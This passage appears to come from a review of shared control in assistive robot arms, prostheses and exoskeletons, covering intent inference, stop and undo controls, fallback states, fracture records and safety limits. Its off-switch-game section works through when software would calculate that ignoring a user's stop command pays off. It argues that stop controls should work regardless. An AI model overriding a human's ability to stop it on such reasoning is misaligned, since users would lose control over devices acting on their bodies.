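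Every kind of feedback made the software's guess match the participant's goal better and change less often. Adding the probabilities made no significant difference to either result. Preferences depended on the task. 52% liked the full display best for the simple shelf, but 48% preferred a single box around the guessed object for the cluttered recycling. One participant couldn't concentrate with the voice reading out probabilities.

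The arm's own movement can also reveal the guess. When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path towards one looks much like the shortest path towards the other. Jinwei Liu and colleagues therefore had the robot choose movements that score well on

legibility = log P(movement | guessed goal) − log P(movement | most similar other goal),

as well as on progress. In practice, the arm swings a little wide to make clear which object it is heading for.

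In a computer simulation, 20 people had to name the robot's guess halfway through each trial. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, and 96% to 99% of the time with legible movement, which is designed to make the guess clear. Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible movement reduced their joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the average reach from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

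Some people in the simulation found the most legible setting too assertive. Jinwei Liu and colleagues warn that a confident wrong guess could be harder to ignore when the robot acts it out. But a user who wants her phone would see early that the arm was going for the cup. Whether that helps depends on how easily she can correct the arm.

### How much automation do disabled users want?

Two studies with disabled participants give only limited support to engineers' common assumption that disabled users want a robot to do as much as possible.

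Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Most of them could not pick up any of the six test objects without help. One group steered the gripper by hand, while the other clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it.

By the end, the manual group had improved with practice and took about as long as the automatic group, but the automatic group needed far less effort. *Clinical Activities*, from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, reports that the automatic group was still faster with objects on a shelf near the floor, which were awkward to reach manually.

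The saved effort did not make people more satisfied. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues report in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* that satisfaction in the same study averaged 2.19 for manual control and 2.00 for automatic, on a scale from −3 to +3. With so few people, this gap is too small to show that manual control is more satisfying. Each group also used only one mode for the tests, so the scores don't come from people who had tried both.

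In the automatic group, participants who performed worse, needing more clicks, were much less satisfied (r = −0.90). In the manual group the relation was weak (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than the machine's. In interviews, participants thought that automation could help them but also liked being in charge.

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested a robot arm that used a fork to feed pieces of fruit to ten people with impaired arm movement. In the least automated version, the user chose the fork's angle for picking up the fruit, its angle on arriving at the mouth, and when it should approach. Three other versions each automated one of these choices. The researchers also made the robot fail on purpose in some trials. Eight more people with disabilities watched the versions on video.

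Neither group showed a statistically significant preference for any level of automation. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate preference, and automating one choice out of three did little to reduce the effort. Even in the least automated version, the robot planned and carried out every movement. One participant, who owned an arm with no automation, said that getting a piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes, while the trials took a minute and a half on average.

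Participants would accept a robot that failed to pick up food about 30% of the time and made errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. None of them noticed when the robot waited an extra five seconds before approaching. The six people with the most severe impairments rated the robot more highly than the other four. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder impairments expected more of it.

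The comments suggest that people care about which decisions they keep as well as how many. One man wanted to give a single command, control the robot's speed, and leave everything else to the robot. Another was happy with automation but wanted the robot to ask him what to do if something went wrong. A single dial from "manual" to "automatic" couldn't give either man what he asked for.

Who set up the automation may also matter. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that people kept much of their sense of agency when a household robot worked by itself if they had programmed it.

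### Feeling in control without giving commands

A user may feel in control without giving any commands if the device responds to what she does naturally. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from people who had tried two feeding robots. One robot used sensors in glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements, and offered the next bite when the user seemed ready. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two with them tried it. The other robot monitored the user's face for signs of discomfort and adjusted how fast it approached and how close it came. Twenty-six people, all unimpaired, tried that one.

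Most people who commented on control felt they had it when the robot responded to them. One of the two impaired participants said, "I'm in control of the meal." Hardly anyone had to think about signalling, which was especially welcome during conversation. But a few people preferred a robot that waited for them to open their mouths, because then they knew exactly what made it move. Some people who used the glasses felt they had to stay unnaturally still, which can weaken the feeling of control.

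People can also feel more in control than they are. One participant in the face-watching study said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions," but the software adjusted only the robot's speed and final distance. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such systems could also have an explicit safety override, and the participant's comment is a good reason to include one.

Most of this evidence comes from single-session studies. Someone who enjoys being understood by a feeding robot at one meal may like it less after a month of mistimed bites. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, recommends longer studies in everyday settings and standard measures of both autonomy and sense of agency.

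### When the device is worn

Ruth can't share control of her ankle in quite the same way. A reach with Jinwei Liu and colleagues' robot arm took about ten seconds, which leaves time to watch and correct it, but a whole stride may take only a second and a half. Ruth can't read a screen during push-off, and exaggerating a movement to show her the software's prediction could trip her. A wrong prediction is also more serious for her than a robot arm starting towards the wrong cup, because the exoskeleton will have moved her leg before she can correct it.

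The blending rule also works differently. A joystick command is only a signal, so the software can multiply it by (1 − a) before anything moves. In an exoskeleton, the user's muscles act on the joint directly:

total torque = muscle torque + motor torque.

The software controls only the device's contribution to the movement. It can add to what Ruth is doing, but it can reduce her share only by pushing against her. Even help that people have chosen can make them feel less in control, as healthy wearers of Schäfer and colleagues' hip exoskeleton reported.

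The user's goal is also harder to guess because the sensors pick up the device's own effects. If the motor of an arm exoskeleton pushes the hand towards a cup, software that treated this movement as new evidence would raise the probability that the user wants the cup, even though the motor moved the hand. The software has to subtract the movement that the motor caused, or use a signal that shows the user's contribution separately.

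The signal a device reads from its user may include movements she doesn't intend. Tremor is rhythmic, so a filter can remove much of it, but with a delay. A spasm can be as strong as a deliberate command. Fatigue weakens the signal, so a device that treats a weak signal as the user giving up control would take more control when she is tired and least able to resist it.

One response is to train the software on the individual user. *Personalized ML-based wearable robot control improves impaired arm function* (Arnold, 2025) describes a wearable robot for the arm that detects when its user intends to move, using motion and compression sensors and a model fitted to that person. It is difficult to support the arm strongly without hindering the user's own movements.

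People who can't move their arms at all need another way to give commands. *User Based Development and Test of the EXOTIC Exoskeleton* (Thøgersen, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) presents an arm exoskeleton that people with tetraplegia control with the tongue while software automates part of the movement. The command is again a separate signal, as with a joystick, but the arm that moves is the user's own.

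### A prosthetic wrist

A prosthesis also receives the user's commands as signals, usually from muscles in the residual limb, so its software can blend them with its own commands or replace them. The user often has only a few clear signals to control a wrist and a whole hand, which makes it attractive to let the software handle part of the movement.

Liang and colleagues describe a shared-control system that Vasile and colleagues built for the Hannes prosthesis. As the user reaches for an object, software uses a camera to turn the wrist to a suitable angle. The user still decides when to move from one phase to the next and when to grasp.

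It seems sensible to let the software turn the wrist and the user close the hand. Turning the wrist with muscle signals is tedious, and if the software gets the angle wrong, the user can see the mistake before the hand touches anything. Closing the hand is riskier, because a camera may show a mug clearly without showing that it is too hot to hold or that the user was reaching past it.

Automation might also change how the hand feels. In *Breathe with Me*, Wald, Maimon and colleagues (2025) had 26 volunteers steer a small robot arm that also rose and fell slightly. The arm felt more like part of their body when it moved in time with their breathing. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people can have this sense of ownership without a sense of agency. A prosthetic hand could therefore feel like the user's own and still seem to act by itself, so researchers should ask users about ownership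 and agency separately.

### Sharing the load in ExosK

ExosK, an arm exoskeleton from Rennes in France, divides a movement according to the user's strength. It is for people who can still move their arms but struggle to lift a bottle or a glass, for instance because of a stroke or multiple sclerosis. The device infers the user's intended movement and assists it. In Inria's *Cartographier les capacités musculaires pour mieux commander l’exosquelette* (2026), Charles Pontonnier, who leads one of the research teams, says the help should depend on the task and on what the person can do. It should also keep the person's effort below a set limit, because working at full strength would tire them too quickly.

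The researchers first measured the strength of more than 30 disabled people at the shoulder and elbow, using a machine common in rehabilitation clinics. The machine's measurement error can be a large part of the reading for a very weak person, so they had to find ways to correct it. They entered the measurements into a model of each person's muscles and skeleton, which the software uses to calculate a "force polytope", a three-dimensional shape that shows how hard the hand can push or pull in every direction. The shape changes with the position of the arm.

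A simplified version of the rule would be

device force = force needed − (ceiling × user's strength).

Lifting a one-litre bottle takes about 10 newtons, ignoring the weight of the arm. If the user can lift with 8 newtons in that position and her ceiling is 50% of that, she supplies 4 newtons and the device supplies 6. With her arm stretched out, she might manage only 4 newtons, so she would supply 2 and the device 8.

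This is almost the opposite of assist-as-needed therapy, but it suits a device for daily life. The user is the obvious person to set the upper limit.

So far, the researchers have tested the shared control only on people without impairments. Fatigue will be important in the coming trials with disabled users. Suppose a user's strength falls from 8 newtons in the morning to 5 in the evening, but the model still uses the morning figure. The device keeps supplying 6 newtons, and she has to supply the other 4, which is now 80% of her strength instead of 50%. To keep her effort within the limit she chose, the software would have to detect that she is tiring, or she would need an easy way to tell it.

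## How can the user stop, correct or undo the device?

If a robot arm on a table reaches for the wrong cup, the user can press a button to freeze it. But a leg exoskeleton may be holding its wearer up when she presses the button, and she can fall if its motors go slack while one of her feet is in the air.

Stationary gait robots mostly protect patients from falling when the device stops. Many hold the patient in a harness, and the Lokomat, which moves a patient's legs on a treadmill, stops at once if its sensors measure unsafe forces, according to *Comment on "Assessing Effectiveness and Costs in Robot-Mediated Lower Limbs Rehabilitation"*. People in worn exoskeletons have less protection. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* points out that they already find it hard to recover their balance, and the device adds weight to their legs. The FDA's list of nine exoskeleton risks, in *Relevance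 of hazards in exoskeleton applications*, includes unexpected stops and unexpected movements in the same entry.

### Safe fallback states

Designers therefore have to choose a fallback state, the condition a device goes into when it stops or fails. If Phoenix, an exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries, loses power, its knees lock and its hips move freely, much like ordinary unpowered leg braces, according to the FDA record that Innolitics (2019) republishes. A competing device, Indego, does the same. A locked knee can bear weight when straight but gives much less support if it locks while bent in mid-swing, so the wearer still needs her crutches and the therapist or spotter who must accompany her.

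ReWalk, an earlier exoskeleton for the same group, instead lowers its wearer if it loses all power. Her weight turns the motors, whose magnets resist the turning, so she sinks slowly into a sitting position, a "graceful collapse" in the words of the FDA record (also republished by Innolitics, 2014). In normal use, ReWalk returns to standing when the wearer stops the walking motion. Its software blocks any command to sit down while she is walking, because that movement would make her fall.

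A prosthetic knee needs a different fallback because there is no shin muscle or second motor to help. When the battery runs low, the prototype in *Design and Testing of an Emg-Controlled Semi-Active Knee Prosthesis* switches off its motor and becomes stiff enough to resist sudden bending. If it loses the muscle signal, it stays in the mode for standing on the leg and won't begin a swing until the signal returns.

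Self-balancing exoskeletons are even harder to stop safely. *Bioinspired Postural Controllers for a Locked-Ankle Exoskeleton Targeting Complete SCI Users* describes one that has no stable position to default to and whose user could not catch herself with crutches. The paper suggests either duplicating the critical parts, so that the device keeps working if one fails, or fitting an airbag.

Some devices have more than one way to stop. Kinesis, a walking exoskeleton described in *Hybrid FES-robot cooperative control of ambulatory gait rehabilitation exoskeleton*, locks its knee motor if the joint moves too far, then moves the knee to a safe position. It also has a mechanical button that cuts all power. The button is useful if the motor is out of control, but a poor choice if the motor is working and the wearer only wants to stand still.

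A badly designed fallback can be worse than none. In *Offset-Free Patient-Torque Estimation for a Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, Cao, Tang and Li (2026) simulated a controller that planned each movement within limits on torque, speed and position. When they tightened the torque limit, the controller failed in 18% to 50% of its attempts to find a plan that met every limit. Its fallback then drove the knee into the mechanical end-stop at up to 8.11 radians (about 465°) per second. A simpler controller that only capped the torque never reached the end-stop.

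### The off-switch game

An engineer can wire in a stop button without any theory, but software that chooses its own actions to benefit the user might calculate that ignoring the button would be better for her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a machine would achieve its goal better by letting a person stop it.

In the off-switch game, a machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The machine is built to do what is best for the human but has incomplete information about what that is. A rational human allows only actions that benefit her, so waiting replaces harmful outcomes with a payoff of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both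 benefit and harm.

Suppose Ruth's exoskeleton could give her a stronger push, which is worth +1 to her with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Not pushing is worth 0.

| What the device does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes without asking | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) | −0.2 |
| Defers to a user who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |
| Defers to a user who errs 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−2) | 0.46 |
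| Defers to a user who never errs, but stopping costs 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) | 0.2 |

If stopping carries no penalty, deferring to Ruth is the best option unless she errs more than about 43% of the time. The penalty matters more for a worn device, because stopping it can make the user stumble. If the penalty is 1 and Ruth errs 10% of the time, the value of deferring falls to 0.04, barely better than never attempting the push.

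The example assumes that the device has the probabilities right, that it values outcomes exactly as Ruth does, and that there is only one decision. It also assumes that she has time to judge the push and that answering takes no effort. None of this is realistic for a push that lasts a fraction of a second.

The argument also weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If the push were good with probability 0.95, acting would be worth 0.85 and deferring to a user who errs 10% of the time would be worth 0.845. The software would do slightly better by ignoring her if its confidence was justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. They add that this reasoning clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Software might still mistake Ruth's tremor or slow reply for poor judgment.

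She and the device may also have different information. The device might detect her foot slipping before she feels it, while only she knows that she is about to turn. Garber, Subramani and colleagues showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that in such cases the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. Giving the human more information can also make the machine defer less.

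So a device's stop control should work whatever the software calculates, without the device first having to work out whether stopping is worthwhile. Designers should also provide a good fallback state, so that stopping causes as little trouble as possible. The game is a better guide to lasting changes in the settings than to stopping, because Ruth can consider a new setting while sitting down and loses almost nothing by rejecting it.

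### Learning from a push

People often correct a machine by pushing it. Many robots yield to the push and then return to their original plan, so the user has to push again next time. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats a push as evidence that the plan was wrong.

Their robot arm scores each possible path by a few features, such as the height of a cup above the table, and gives each feature a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the software estimates the path they wanted and updates the weights:

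new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path),

where α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose that the weight on height starts at 0, α is 0.5, and a push lowers the cup from 0.8 to 0.5 on the robot's scale. The new weight is −0.15, so the robot now prefers lower paths and replans the rest of the movement.

Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, pushed a robot arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, carried the cup too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections than when it only yielded to them. They rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the arm that only yielded. But they did not find the learning arm more predictable, and one person said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into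 another mode".

The robot can also learn things from a push that the user didn't intend. Someone who pushes a cup down may tilt it by accident, and the robot may learn to tilt cups. In a second study, with 12 people, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that updated every weight after a push with one that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. The selective robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. When only the height needed correcting, though, the selective robot ended up with a less accurate height.

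The timing of a correction is informative too. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. What people did after stepping in was especially useful for inferring their goal, and the robot's behaviour just beforehand helped predict when they would step in. A device that learned which of its behaviours tend to precede corrections might change course before the user had to intervene.

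These experiments used robot arms that people touched only to correct them. Ruth's leg presses on her exoskeleton at every step, so the software cannot identify a correction from contact alone. It would have to detect departures from her usual pattern of force, and some of those would not be corrections.

### Correction, spasm, stumble or bump

A spasm can push against the motor just as a deliberate correction does, and Cao and colleagues note that the direction of the torque doesn't show which it is. In their simulation, a torque of 15 newton-metres opposed the knee's movement, somewhat more than it takes to hold the lower leg out against gravity. A spring-like controller let this torque move the knee about 29° off course. When the software estimated and cancelled the torque, the error fell to 0.04°.

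That is impressive if the torque comes from a spasm, but if the user is trying to stop the machine, the better controller makes it harder for her to do so.

Resistance from spasticity grows with the speed of the movement, according to the definition in *Adaptive Torque Control of Exoskeletons under Spasticity Conditions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A device that met resistance could therefore test for spasticity by slowing down and checking whether the resistance faded. This test would be weak by itself, because a user who was resisting only to slow the device down would also relax.

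An exoskeleton that treated a stumble as a request to stop and went limp would withdraw its help when the user needed it most. In *Efficacy of stumble recovery assistance in a knee exoskeleton*, healthy people with a simulated impairment recovered better when the device bent and straightened the knee as soon as it detected a stumble. *Ground Perturbation Detection via Lower-Limb Kinematic States During Locomotion* (2024) proposes detecting stumbles from the movement of the legs.

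A user who dislikes the device's push will probably resist it on many strides, while a bump from a passer-by usually happens once. Repetition is therefore a reason to take resistance seriously, but it doesn't rule out a spasm, because spasms can also recur at the same point in the stride.

Some robots need stronger evidence before they learn from a correction. The arm in *MOMO* (2026) stores a correction only after the user has put a threshold amount of energy into making it. For a disabled user, the threshold should depend on her strength, because otherwise the device will learn only from people who can push hard.

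A device is probably safest if it reacts quickly but learns slowly. When Ruth resists, her exoskeleton can ease off at once, unless that would make her fall. If she resists the same way on many strides, it can wait until she has stopped walking and then ask whether she wants a gentler push from now on. Easing off for a spasm gives her one poor step, but learning from it could give her poor steps for weeks.

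### When the software can't represent the complaint

Ruth may resist the push because a strap is digging into her shin. If the software can change only the strength and timing of the push, it may treat her resistance as a request for less help. She would then lose the help while the strap continued to hurt her.

This resembles the problem of a phone missing from a robot arm's list of possible goals. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates how well the features in its model explain each push. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, much of the effort was probably aimed at something outside the model, and the robot learns little from the push.

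Twelve people tried this method on a robot arm. When the robot had no feature for what they were correcting, the method brought it closer to the behaviour they had been asked to teach than learning equally from every push did. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods performed about equally well.

The method can still fail when two things change together. In another experiment, people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, a preference the robot could not represent. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, a preference it could represent, and from one such path the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. Ruth's strap could mislead her exoskeleton in the same way, because a weaker push would make the strap hurt less. The device should therefore let her report that something is wrong without choosing from its list of settings.

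### Users who can't press a button, speak or push back

The ReWalk exoskeleton swings the leg only after the wearer tilts her upper body forward, so she can stop by doing nothing. She doesn't need a free hand or speech, but she must be able to control her trunk. A device could use another signal that its user can reliably repeat, such as a tongue movement, and stop when the signal stops. A device that stopped only on command would keep moving whenever its user couldn't give one.

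Researchers have also used electrodes on the scalp to look for a brain response when a device makes a mistake. In *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, eight healthy students wore an arm orthosis that sometimes moved the wrong way for a quarter of a second. They pressed a button with the other hand when they noticed, so that the researchers could compare the button presses with the brain recordings.

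Evidence from disabled people is more limited. In *Error-Related Neural Responses Recorded by Electroencephalography During Post-stroke Rehabilitation Movements*, Kumar, Fang and colleagues (2019) recorded EEG from 15 stroke patients during an exercise. The patients' brain responses differed between attempts they completed in time and attempts they didn't, and the difference resembled known error signals. But a patient who fails an exercise may be reacting to her own performance, and that is no reason to stop the robot.

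Researchers also can't always tell what the brain is reacting to. In *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit*, participants may have responded to a cursor on the screen instead of the suit's movement. Even a reliable error signal would show only that something seemed wrong. It could prompt the device to pause or ask, but it shouldn't be the user's only way to stop the device.

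Users can't react to harm they don't feel. People with paraplegia typically can't feel pain or discomfort in their legs, as *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* notes, so sensors and fixed limits have to protect them. Software could also learn to recognise danger from other people's reports. In *Physiology-informed layered sensing for intelligent human-exoskeleton interaction* (2025), seven people walked while an ankle exoskeleton gave small, unexpected pushes, and they pressed a handheld emergency button when they felt unstable. The trials tested whether sensors could detect the danger. A detector based on data from such people could easily miss the early signs of a fall in someone who walks differently.

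A trained companion can also press stop. The user and companion should agree in advance on what the companion will look for, especially if the user can't speak while walking.

### Four kinds of control

Stopping a movement doesn't undo what the device has learned, and the user may intend a correction to be temporary. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) explains that when user and robot share control, a push can change the current movement without changing the robot's long-term behaviour. A user might want this when stepping round a puddle.

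| Control | What it should do | What the ReWalk and Phoenix records describe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the current movement safely and leave the settings alone | Wearers can stop walking |
| Correct | Change the current movement, and later ones only if the user agrees | Wearers choose or trigger actions such as standing and walking, with no mention of learning from pushes |
| Return to earlier settings | Bring back a saved version | Clinicians can adjust the device, with no mention of a restore control for the wearer |
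| Switch learning off | Keep the current settings and prevent further adaptation | No mention of learning or of a switch for it |

In these records, clinicians consistently control the lasting settings, though the records are summaries and may leave out some functions. Clinicians can adjust how far the ReWalk's joints bend and how fast they move, partly to suit the wearer's preferences, but the personal model comes without the software to do this. The newer ReWalk 7 has controls on the wrist and crutch for the wearer, while therapists configure it with a separate handheld device, according to FDA (2025). An older set of FDA slides lists therapist control of modes and settings as a common feature of exoskeletons. A US rule requires makers to test manual override controls "if present", so it does not itself require a device to have them.

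It makes sense to involve a clinician in choosing new settings, because a bad one could injure a user who can't feel her legs. There is much less reason to involve the clinician when the user wants to return to a setting that the clinician has approved and she has already walked with. A restore button could offer a few of these settings, and the device could switch to the chosen one while she was seated or standing with support. She should then try it carefully, because her body may have changed since she last used it. After a month of learning to walk with a stronger push, for example, she may find the earlier, gentler one unfamiliar.

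If a device keeps the data that led to an unwanted change and goes on learning, it may soon make the same change again after the user restores her old settings. Song and Kang's controller, which revises itself at every third heel strike, could begin to do so within a few steps. The restore button should also pause learning until the user turns it back on, and let her discard the data collected since the saved version. While learning is off, the device would still have to track the timing of her steps to help her walk. A software update from the maker could also overwrite her saved versions, so she should be able to copy them before deciding whether to accept it.

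## Which limits should hold whatever the user or the algorithm asks?

A stop button protects people only from harm they notice in time. Some of the most serious recorded exoskeleton injuries are broken bones, and several of the people injured had little or no feeling in their legs.

### The record of harm

In May 2026, FDA's *TPLC* database, which follows each type of device through its time on the market, listed 17 reports of problems with powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025. Bone fracture was the most common patient problem, with six reports. Two reports mentioned a limb fracture and one a hip fracture, though these may overlap with the six because one report can have several labels. Seven of the 17 reports identified no fault in the device or mistake in its use.

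These numbers can't show how dangerous exoskeletons are. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that many events go unreported, that a report doesn't prove the device caused the injury, and that the reports don't show how often people use a device. The yearly count rose from one in 2023 to six in 2024, but the FDA says such counts are not meant for judging trends.

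Research papers also often leave out harms. Only 36 of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* gave any information about adverse effects. He, Eguren and colleagues (2018), in *Risk and adverse events related to lower-limb exoskeletons*, found that earlier papers had not considered fracture as a risk and had often treated skin damage as a minor incident. The FDA's list of nine exoskeleton risks, reproduced in *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*, includes falls and related injuries but has no entry for fractures that happen without a fall.

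Stationary gait robots seem to cause mostly milder injuries. In 50 studies, between 8% and 13% of the 985 participants had an adverse event. More than half of the events were damage to or discomfort in the skin and the tissue under it, mainly from cuffs, straps and harnesses. Only three events were clearly severe, though about a quarter were described in too little detail to judge their severity.

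One of the three was a fracture at the top of the shin bone. The patient, who was partly paralysed, had trained in a Lokomat for 18 half-hour sessions and came to the nineteenth with a painful knee. Nobody had reported anything unusual. A scan then showed low bone density, but not low enough to rule out using the robot.

Estimates of how often exoskeleton users break a bone are rough. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* cites a review that put the figure at 3.4%. Lifeward (2026), which makes ReWalk, reports fractures linked to 3% of the devices prescribed since 2013, but 0.3% for 2020 to 2025. It also reports no fractures among 97 German users since 2018.

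ReWalk may well have become safer, but these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the true risk were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of no fractures among 97 people. Lifeward says that 87% of the fractures happened between 2014 and 2019. The other 13% of a 3% total is about 0.4%, so the company may have divided the recent fractures by every device prescribed since 2013, including any that people had stopped using.

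### Why one limit doesn't fit everyone

Paralysed legs lose bone, partly because they carry less weight. Bone density can fall by 3% to 4% a month in the first year after a spinal cord injury, according to *Knowledge Gaps in Biophysical Changes After Powered Robotic Exoskeleton Walking*. At 3% a month, a bone would lose about a sixth of its density in six months, so a torque limit that was safe when a patient left hospital could be too high by the next check-up.

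A torque that is harmless to most people can break a weak bone. The danger is greater when the exoskeleton's hinge is out of line with the user's joint, because some of the torque bends or twists the bone instead of turning the joint. *Overground robotic training effects on walking and secondary health conditions* cites misalignment as one of the main causes of leg fractures in exoskeletons, and notes that clinicians have no clear bone-density threshold for deciding who should not use one.

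Careful screening doesn't remove the risk of fractures. In the study of wheelchair users, one participant broke both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session. An experienced physiotherapist had screened the participant and confirmed that they could stand for 30 minutes, as the maker recommends. The cause is uncertain, but one possibility is the force at heel strike. In such an exoskeleton it reaches about 36% of body weight, far less than the load on a healthy person's foot when they stand on one leg.

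*Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomized trial, also recorded two fractures linked to the exoskeleton. Both happened without a fall, while the participants were first standing and stepping. Radiology reports suggested that both participants might already have had undiagnosed heel fractures. The researchers added foot X-rays to the screening and saw no more fractures linked to the device. If the bones were already broken, an X-ray would have helped, but a lower torque limit might not have.

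Users without sensation also can't report the damage. In *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation*, one participant had a compression fracture of the heel bone and noticed only that the left calf felt warm. The researchers couldn't work out when the injury happened, or whether the exoskeleton or the leg braces in the same trial caused it.

The same is true of pressure sores. Most people loosen a strap that hurts, but someone who can't feel the strap may wear it until the skin breaks down. This user needs a limit on how long the device presses as well as how hard, and somebody has to check the skin afterwards. As of 2019, researchers had not established safe ranges for the pressing and shearing forces a robot may apply during training, so a clinician can't look up the right limits.

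### The layers of a safety envelope

Each layer of a safety envelope can fail, so a device needs several.

A mechanical stop is a block in the joint that prevents it from turning too far. It works even if the power fails or the software crashes, but it doesn't adapt to the user unless someone moves it. If the joint hits the stop at speed, as the knee did in Cao and colleagues' simulation, the impact can injure the leg.

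Limits on torque and speed can slow the joint before it gets that far. *Review of adaptive control for stroke lower limb exoskeleton rehabilitation robot* recommends setting a maximum movement speed and a maximum motor torque. These caps should sit outside the learning system, in a small separate program that the learning software can't rewrite. With a cap of 12 newton-metres, the motor then delivers 12 even if the learned controller's command is 30. If high torque only subtracted points from the score that the software maximises, a big enough gain in comfort or symmetry could outweigh the penalty.

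Another layer limits how much the settings may change each day. In *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a review of 38 studies, problems such as red skin, tired muscles and local pain were most common when people first wore a device or after the training became more intense. If Ruth's exoskeleton could raise its peak torque by at most 0.5 newton-metres a day, going from 9 to 12 would take at least six days, and she could stop if her knee began to ache. The torque cap is still needed, because increases of 0.5 a day would add up to 15 newton-metres in a month.

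The last layer affects which settings the software tries at all. The preference-learning methods described earlier sometimes offer a setting because they know little about it and it might turn out to be good. A safe search treats uncertainty about harm the other way round. It tries a setting only if

predicted harm + 2 × uncertainty ≤ limit.

Suppose that Ruth's knee tends to bend backwards when the exoskeleton pushes, and her therapist wants to keep this below 5°. The software may try a push only if the predicted bend plus twice its uncertainty is below that limit. At 12 newton-metres, the model predicts 3° with an uncertainty of 0.5°, which gives 4°, so the software may try it. At 15 newton-metres, the model predicts 3.6° with an uncertainty of 1°, which gives 5.6°, so the software may not try it yet. If Ruth then walks safely at 13 newton-metres and the uncertainty at 15 falls to 0.5°,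 the total drops to 4.6° and the software may try 15.

This kind of search needs a starting setting that is already known to be safe and a sensor for the harm it is meant to prevent. Without a pressure sensor under the strap, the software could search cautiously to protect Ruth's knee and fail to detect a sore developing on her shin. Even with both, the search allows some mistakes. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, a setting that only just passes the test has about a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, and the chance is higher if the model underestimates its errors.

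### Slowing down before the limit

A moving leg takes time to stop, so cutting the motor when the joint reaches its limit is too late. A barrier rule slows the joint as it gets close. One simple version is

allowed speed = 4 per second × (limit − angle).

Suppose a therapy robot is bending a patient's knee and the clinician has set a limit of 60°. At 50° there are 10° left, so the knee may bend at up to 40° per second. At 58° it may bend at only 8° per second, and at 60° the allowed speed is zero. If the learned controller commands 30° per second, the rule does not change the command at 50° but reduces it to 8° per second at 58°.

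In theory, the knee never quite reaches the limit. The remaining angle can shrink by at most four times its own size per second, so after t seconds it is at least

remaining angle at the start × e^(−4t).

A knee that starts 10° from the limit therefore has at least 1.35° left after half a second. A smaller multiplier would make the rule more cautious. With 2 instead of 4, a knee at 50° could move at only 20° per second.

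Now suppose the patient develops a contracture, a shortening of muscle or other soft tissue that reduces how far the joint can move, and the safe limit falls to 45°. At 40°, the knee may now bend at up to 20° per second. A robot still using the old limit would allow 80° per second at the same angle and would keep bending the knee past 45°.

So the rule is only as good as its estimate of the limit. A clinician has to remeasure the patient's range from time to time, and spasticity makes this harder because it depends on the speed of the movement. The robot's angle reading can also be wrong. If a cuff slips and the sensor reads 5° too low, a 45° limit on the robot lets the knee reach 50°.

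The motor must also be strong enough to follow the rule. A knee moving at 40° per second under the rule must decelerate at 160° per second squared. If the patient's weight is driving the joint, that may take more torque than the cap permits, so designers need to check that their limits are compatible.

A rule about joint angles doesn't prevent falls either, because someone can fall with every joint inside its permitted range. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes a study in which programming errors in the exoskeleton caused two people to fall a total of three times, and an overhead tether caught them. The veterans' trial suggests that a person can also break a heel while just standing up.

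Tighter limits aren't always safer. A low torque cap could prevent the stronger, faster movement a person needs to recover from a stumble. One answer is a higher cap that applies only for the moment after the device detects a stumble. But a false alarm would then deliver the stronger movement to someone walking normally, so the higher cap must still be one the user's bones can withstand.

### What the standards cover

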